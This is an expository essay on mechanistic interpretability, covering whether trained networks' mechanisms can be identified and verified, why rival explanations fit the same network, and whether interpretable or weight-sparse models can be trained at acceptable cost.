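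Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from Stander and colleagues' account. This failure doesn't refute the account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues may have made pessimistic ones. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal experiments, which change parts of a network and observe the effect, on a network that could not be working in the way Stander and colleagues described. The effects were still in the same direction as in the original experiments. An explanation can therefore pass this kind of test without being right, and the attempt at a proof exposed gaps that the experiments had not.

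### Predicting where training ends

All these explanations came from studying networks after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, predicted part of the mechanism beforehand. A network can use up to 120 independent patterns to encode the 120 rearrangements, but Jeong and colleagues calculated from the task's symmetry alone that it would need only 16, corresponding to the entries of a four-by-four matrix. There are two possible sets of 16, one for each four-by-four representation.

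Jeong and colleagues trained 20 networks from different starting points. All of the networks memorised the training examples within 390 steps, but half took more than 64,050 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy on new ones. When the researchers restricted the encoding to one of the predicted sets from the start, reaching that accuracy took about 150 steps.

Jeong and colleagues also prevented some networks from using the predicted patterns. For example, if the encoding shows only whether each rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, the network can work out only whether the answer is even or odd. Sixty rearrangements fit each case, so no network can get more than one answer in 60 right. Restricted networks reached the calculated accuracy limits but did not exceed them. Unrestricted networks moved towards the predicted patterns by themselves, long before their test accuracy rose.

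On these tasks, training doesn't choose arbitrarily from everything the network could represent. These networks may differ from the fractured, entangled skull network because of their task, since they saw only 40 percent of the pairs and had to get the rest right. But the calculation was possible because groups have perfect symmetry, and nobody has a comparable description of English. The patterns also describe only how the network encodes its inputs, so two networks could share them and still compute the answer differently.

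### Tracing a language model's answers

Two Anthropic papers from March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the most detailed attempt to trace a commercial language model's computations. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the hidden layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then draw a graph for a single prompt showing which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

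One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas became active and combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to find its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1.

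The published examples are successes, but the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the hidden layers with the best imitation left the most likely next token unchanged in only about half of cases. Each graph therefore adds error terms for whatever the features failed to capture. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

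These results rule out the extreme claim that a language model contains nothing people could explain, but they are far from a complete account. Each graph covers one prompt, so it cannot show whether the model uses the same path for every question about capitals or only for some.

It is also uncertain how much a finding about one model reveals about another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same circuit" could mean one that does the same job, appears at the same stage of training, sits in similar layers, connects to similar parts, or has similar weights.

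Trott tested two of these on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each compute one attention pattern. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token in models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. Such heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their positions varied more than their timing. Trott measured only where the heads attended, which doesn't establish how the rest of the model used the information. Still, the regular timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that each training run produces a disordered structure unrelated to the others.

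### Several explanations of one lamp

People can also find a mechanism that fits a network without finding the one it uses. The second staircase-lamp network shows how this can happen:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

One explanation is that h₁ detects whether at least one switch is up, h₂ detects whether both are, and the lamp lights in the first case unless the second also holds. Another possible explanation is that h₁ already contains the answer and the output merely copies it, since h₁ equals 1 exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Both explanations match all four settings of the switches.

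An intervention can distinguish between these explanations. When both switches are up, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. Changing h₁ alone to 1, its value when only one switch is up, makes the output 1 − 2 = −1, so the lamp stays off, as the "at least one but not both" explanation predicts. If the output copied its answer from h₁, the lamp would light.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used tests of this kind on a trained network that computes the same lamp rule with two hidden layers of three units each. The network is so small that they could try every possible location for an algorithm's intermediate steps. They compared only two candidate algorithms, and both passed the intervention test perfectly, each at several locations.

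They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network. Many different subnetworks computed the lamp rule on their own without error, and each subnetwork's activations fit several interpretations of its units as logic gates. The criteria interpretability researchers use therefore did not identify a unique algorithm, circuit or interpretation.

Rival explanations fit the lamp unusually easily because there are only four settings to test them against. A task with more inputs would rule out more candidates, but a larger network would also allow more. The disputes over group composition suggest that the problem also arises in other tasks, though in that case the rival explanations turned out to be compatible.

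How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Someone who only wants to know when the lamp will light can use any of the explanations. But rival explanations can lead to different predictions for untested inputs. If the lamp's switches became sliders, for example, it would matter whether the network counts. For people who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria and combining several different tests.

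### When any mechanism fits any network

Philosophers of computing have faced a more general form of this problem. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If someone labels the first state as the first step of any chosen program, the second as the second step, and so on, then the rock runs that program under that labelling.

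Philosophers commonly reply that a real computer would also have done the right thing if its input had been different, whereas Putnam's labels cover only what actually happened. Interventions on a network meet this requirement because they test what would have happened. But they are not enough if researchers may translate between activations and an algorithm's steps in any way they like. Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a translation can match any network to any algorithm.

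Suppose a network with random weights produces a different pattern of activations for each of the 1,024 settings of ten switches. A table with 1,024 entries could translate each pattern into the number of switches that are on. Someone could claim to have found a counting mechanism in the network, even though it never learned to count and the counts come entirely from the table. Intervention tests also use the reverse translation, from counts to activations, which can be designed to produce whichever activations make the rest of the network give the required output. Sutter and colleagues did this with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, and their translations still passed every intervention test.

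A similar difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, and researchers name each feature after the text that activates it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that features from transformers with random weights were about as interpretable, by the standard automatic measures, as features from trained transformers. Text already contains many patterns, and a random network can preserve some of them. An interpretable feature is therefore only weak evidence that training produced it.

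These results undermine some claims of success, but they do not support the argument from universality. They show that a flexible enough method finds a mechanism whether or not the network has learned one, which does not imply that trained networks have no mechanism.

One of several proposed restrictions is to allow only simple translations, such as weighted sums of activations. Davies and Khakzar describe a trade-off between simple and powerful probes, which are small classifiers used to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the right labels whatever the network contains, but a simple one may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

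Another restriction is to count the translation as part of the explanation's length. The table of 1,024 labels would then make the explanation of the supposed counting mechanism very long, while one line would be enough to describe the genuine counting network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework along these lines. It treats interpretation as a search for the simplest explanation that remains faithful to the network, and it requires the explanation's parts to fit together in the same way as the network's parts. This handles the worst cases, but the problems of measuring simplicity remain.

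*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) instead lists conditions that an interpretation must satisfy. It has to describe approximately what each component does, and these descriptions have to combine into an account of the whole. The paper applies the conditions to a transformer that decides whether logical formulas with two parts in each clause can be true.

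The easiest safeguard is to try the method on a control, such as a network with random weights or one known to work differently. If the method finds the same mechanism there, its success on a trained network is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The modular-addition account is better supported than most by these standards, because its translation is short (five pairs of sines and cosines) and identifies parts the network needs.

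### A chip whose design is known

A method can also fail on a system that people understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They had complete data on its 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

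One of their experiments removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing some transistors stopped only one of the games. Such a transistor helps to carry out a basic operation that only that game needs, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that it was a transistor for Donkey Kong. Other methods found patterns in the activity but did not reveal how the chip is organised into registers, an arithmetic unit and a clock.

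Jonas and Kording studied a chip that engineers had designed in parts with stated roles, so its structure was about as transparent as that of any machine its size. Standard methods still failed to explain it, and more data would not have helped, because they already had all of it. So when standard methods fail to explain a trained network, the methods may be at fault.

Part of the trouble is that the 6502 is a universal machine, so the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program and not in the transistors. A network trained to add modulo 113 has no separate program, so its weights have to contain the method. But removing its hidden units one by one would not have revealed it. Nanda and colleagues found it by looking for periodic patterns, which they could recognise because the mathematics of rotation already existed. Nobody yet knows what patterns to look for in most of what a language model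 does.

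## Whether models can be trained to be transparent, and at what cost

If universality alone made networks opaque, training them differently would not help, and anyone who wanted a transparent model would have to choose a kind that can represent fewer functions. Some researchers have chosen such models, while others keep the network and change how they train it.

### Many good models for one table

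In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her examples was predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts estimate this kind of risk with a proprietary program called COMPAS, but three rules did about as well on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

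Rudin and her colleagues have an explanation for why such simple models can do so well. Often many different models fit the same data almost equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, calls them the Rashomon set, a name based on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. If L(f) is a model's error and f* is the best model, the set contains every f with

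L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on two facts, each with its own weight, and every pair of weights within 0.71 of the best pair is accurate enough. On a grid of unit squares whose corners are the whole-number pairs, these accurate pairs fill a circle. A circle of that size always contains at least one corner, so at least one accurate model has whole-number weights, and a bank clerk could use it without a computer. This guarantee is harder to get for models with many weights. With 100 weights, every set within a distance of 5 of the best set would have to be accurate enough.

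Semenova and colleagues suggest getting a rough idea of the Rashomon set's size, without measuring it, by running several different algorithms on the data, such as decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks. If the algorithms all do about equally well, the set is probably large. The team's experiments used classification data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare algorithms.

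Noise is one reason for large Rashomon sets. Suppose two models disagree on 10 percent of cases, and the first is right every time they disagree. Its accuracy is then 10 percentage points higher. If chance events reverse 30 percent of the outcomes, the first model is right on only 70 percent of the disputed cases and the second on 30 percent, so the gap falls to 4 points. If chance reverses 40 percent, the gap is 2 points. Future arrests and loan defaults depend heavily on events that no model has data on, which allows many models to come close to the best one's accuracy.

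Rudin's case is also strongest for tables because their columns already mean something to people. A rule about age and earlier offences is easy to read, but an equally short rule about the brightness of pixel 412 would not be.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The best opaque method, which combines many decision trees, beat the main readable one by less than 5 percent in accuracy on average. Losing that much accuracy might be acceptable in exchange for an explanation, but it might matter a lot if the task is to detect a toxic drug.

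### When a restriction costs accuracy

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse when this happens without having to define "interpretable". They assume only that someone has marked certain models as interpretable and that the learner must pick the one among them that best fits the data. Standard learning theory then divides the error into two parts:

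error of the learned model = error of the best model allowed + extra error from having limited data

Allowing fewer models can never reduce the first part of the error, but it often reduces the second, because the learner has fewer ways to mistake noise for a pattern. Suppose the best unrestricted model has an error of 10 percent and limited data adds 6 points, for a total of 16 percent. If the best interpretable model has an error of 12 percent but limited data adds only 2 points, the total is 14 percent, so the restriction improves accuracy. The second part often shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so with 100 times as much data the totals would be 10.6 and 12.2 percent, and the restriction would reduce accuracy.

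Rudin's examples resemble the first situation, while language models are closer to the second. This is because language models learn from trillions of tokens, and nobody has found a short set of rules that continues text nearly as well.

These results show that many useful tasks don't need a universal class of models. They can't refute the strong conclusion, though, because lists of three rules can represent far fewer functions than large networks can. Someone who believes that expressive power causes opacity would also expect such lists to be readable.

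### Readable forms at unreadable sizes

Restricting a model's form doesn't ensure transparency either. A decision tree is a standard example of a readable model, but a tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,048,576 endpoints. A person can easily follow the 20 questions behind one decision, which isn't possible with a large network, but nobody could read the whole tree and say what it does in general.

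Requiring a model to be a decision tree can make a simple function harder to understand. To compute the parity of 20 switches (whether the number switched on is odd or even), a tree has to check every switch on every path, so it needs 1,048,576 endpoints. A neural network that counts the switches that are on needs 20 hidden units.

Models written as programs can also be opaque. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) proposes learning systems that write their models as source code, but expects the first such systems to produce functions with meaningless names and unlabelled inputs. He concludes that "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model". *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* also describes research on real policy problems which found that interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

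A careless reader can misinterpret even a model with a small, well-chosen form. People usually interpret an additive model by plotting each component at sample points. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out that a component can dip sharply between two of those points. A reader who misses the dip might conclude that one fact about an applicant guarantees a loan, when a small change in another fact could reverse the decision.

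However, the additive form makes this mistake avoidable. Bassan and colleagues use a verification program to rank the inputs by how far a change in each could lower the score. If fixing the top three inputs doesn't guarantee the decision, fixing any other three won't either, so the search only has to find how many inputs from the top of the list are needed. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million possible sets, but once the ranking is known, repeatedly halving the list finds the smallest sufficient number in about five checks.

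### Transformers with most weights at zero

A better test of the strong conclusion would keep the model universal and change only how it learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came close to this by training transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero.

Sparse connections don't have to limit what a network can compute. A series of units that each add a few numbers can replace one unit that adds up 100 inputs, so a sparsely connected network with enough units and layers can compute whatever a densely connected one can. But having only a few connections per unit makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

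After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They trained the models on Python code written by other OpenAI models.

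To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a search program looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a target error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. It switched units off by freezing them at their average activation. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting its units. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, the model did much worse on the tasks.

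The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is lower than for a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause errors, and they did, even with the whole model running.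 Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

The explanation correctly predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task, which is strong evidence for it. But for their manual analysis, Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complicated circuits, concepts were still partly spread across several units that also had other functions.

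For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

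### Checking the sparse circuits

Small circuits are useful only if they reflect how the model actually works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. Drori measured circuit size by counting units instead of connections, so the advantage doesn't come only from each unit having fewer connections.

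Drori then gave the search program a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this more than 95 percent of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned it. By comparison, choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about 10 units. The search can evidently build a new mechanism by switching off the right parts of a network.

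A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should refer to the first person named. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite gender to the second name, which always works on those sentences. They failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81 percent of such sentences.

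Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set inactive units to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and that choice may be partly responsible. Nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold difference holds with a stricter search.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), a follow-up, avoids the problem by examining one weight at a time in the full model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". The rule passed only if, on new text, restoring the weight just where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage and restoring it everywhere else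 undid at most a quarter.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4 percent in an ordinary small language model. Those two models learned from different data, so a fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on the same stories with the same architecture. In the sparse model 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5 percent in the dense one. Sparse training therefore does seem to raise the share that passes. But most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still had no short description that worked, and the descriptions that did work cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

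The timing of the restriction may also matter. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of an image model's weights after training, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The weights became more modular, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The circuits for recognising particular objects had far fewer weights but slightly more units than in the original model, where such a circuit used about 11,000 of the 74,160 units (15 percent). These models kept at least a tenth of their weights, many more than OpenAI's sparsest models, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

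### A reward for short connections

Other researchers reward modularity directly. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu and colleagues give every unit a position in space and charge the network for long connections, much as a brain has to spend material and energy on long nerve fibres. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum over all connections of length × size of weight)

where λ sets how much the connections matter. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. The program also swaps the positions of units during training if that helps to keep connected units close together.

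The new penalty depends on the positions of units, unlike the usual penalties on weights, so units that exchange a lot of information tend to end up near each other. A drawing of the network can then show separate jobs as separate clusters. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) builds on this method for systems that learn by trial and error. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other ways of encouraging clusters in small networks reduce accuracy only slightly.

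But clusters in the wiring don't always correspond to separate jobs. Zhang describes earlier research in which image networks trained to form clusters had smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialised in particular objects. In toy networks with built-in modules, each module took on its own job only when the modules had almost no connections between them. In Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits, by contrast, the modules matched separate jobs.

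### The price of transparency

Wolfram expected machine learning to lose much of its power if it were limited to understandable solutions. The sparse transformers are evidence against a strict version of this claim, since a wider network could predict better and have smaller circuits at the same time. They also contradict the prediction that training can make a model less opaque only if the model gives up universality.

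However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A developer with a fixed budget who chose a sparse model would therefore get a much weaker one, which is the trade-off Ball suspected.

Sparse models are inefficient partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software and training methods could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think they can never fully match the efficiency of dense ones, because connecting arbitrary pairs of units takes extra space on any chip.

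Other restrictions may have smaller drawbacks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted activity rather than weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer of their five-layer model to be active at a time. They had a language model describe what a unit responds to, then use the description to predict the unit's response to new text. These predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 percent for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense one. It was trained only on short children's stories, so the drawbacks for a more capable model are unknown.

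None of these methods for making models transparent has been used to train a frontier model. In a post about the sparse transformers, Gao wrote that his team would probably never be able to train a frontier model directly with their method. The team hopes instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same mechanisms in larger systems.

Gao and colleagues have also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with translators that convert activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. Both models had only four layers, and they call the result preliminary.

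Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix from a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them has only a few connections. This avoids training a new model, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods. They replaced only one of the many matrices in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced all the attention and hidden-layer matrices only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and had to adjust the new weights afterwards because the small errors added up.

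Cost aside, larger models might also be harder to explain. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even a sparse model of the same ability would then have circuits too large for anyone to follow.
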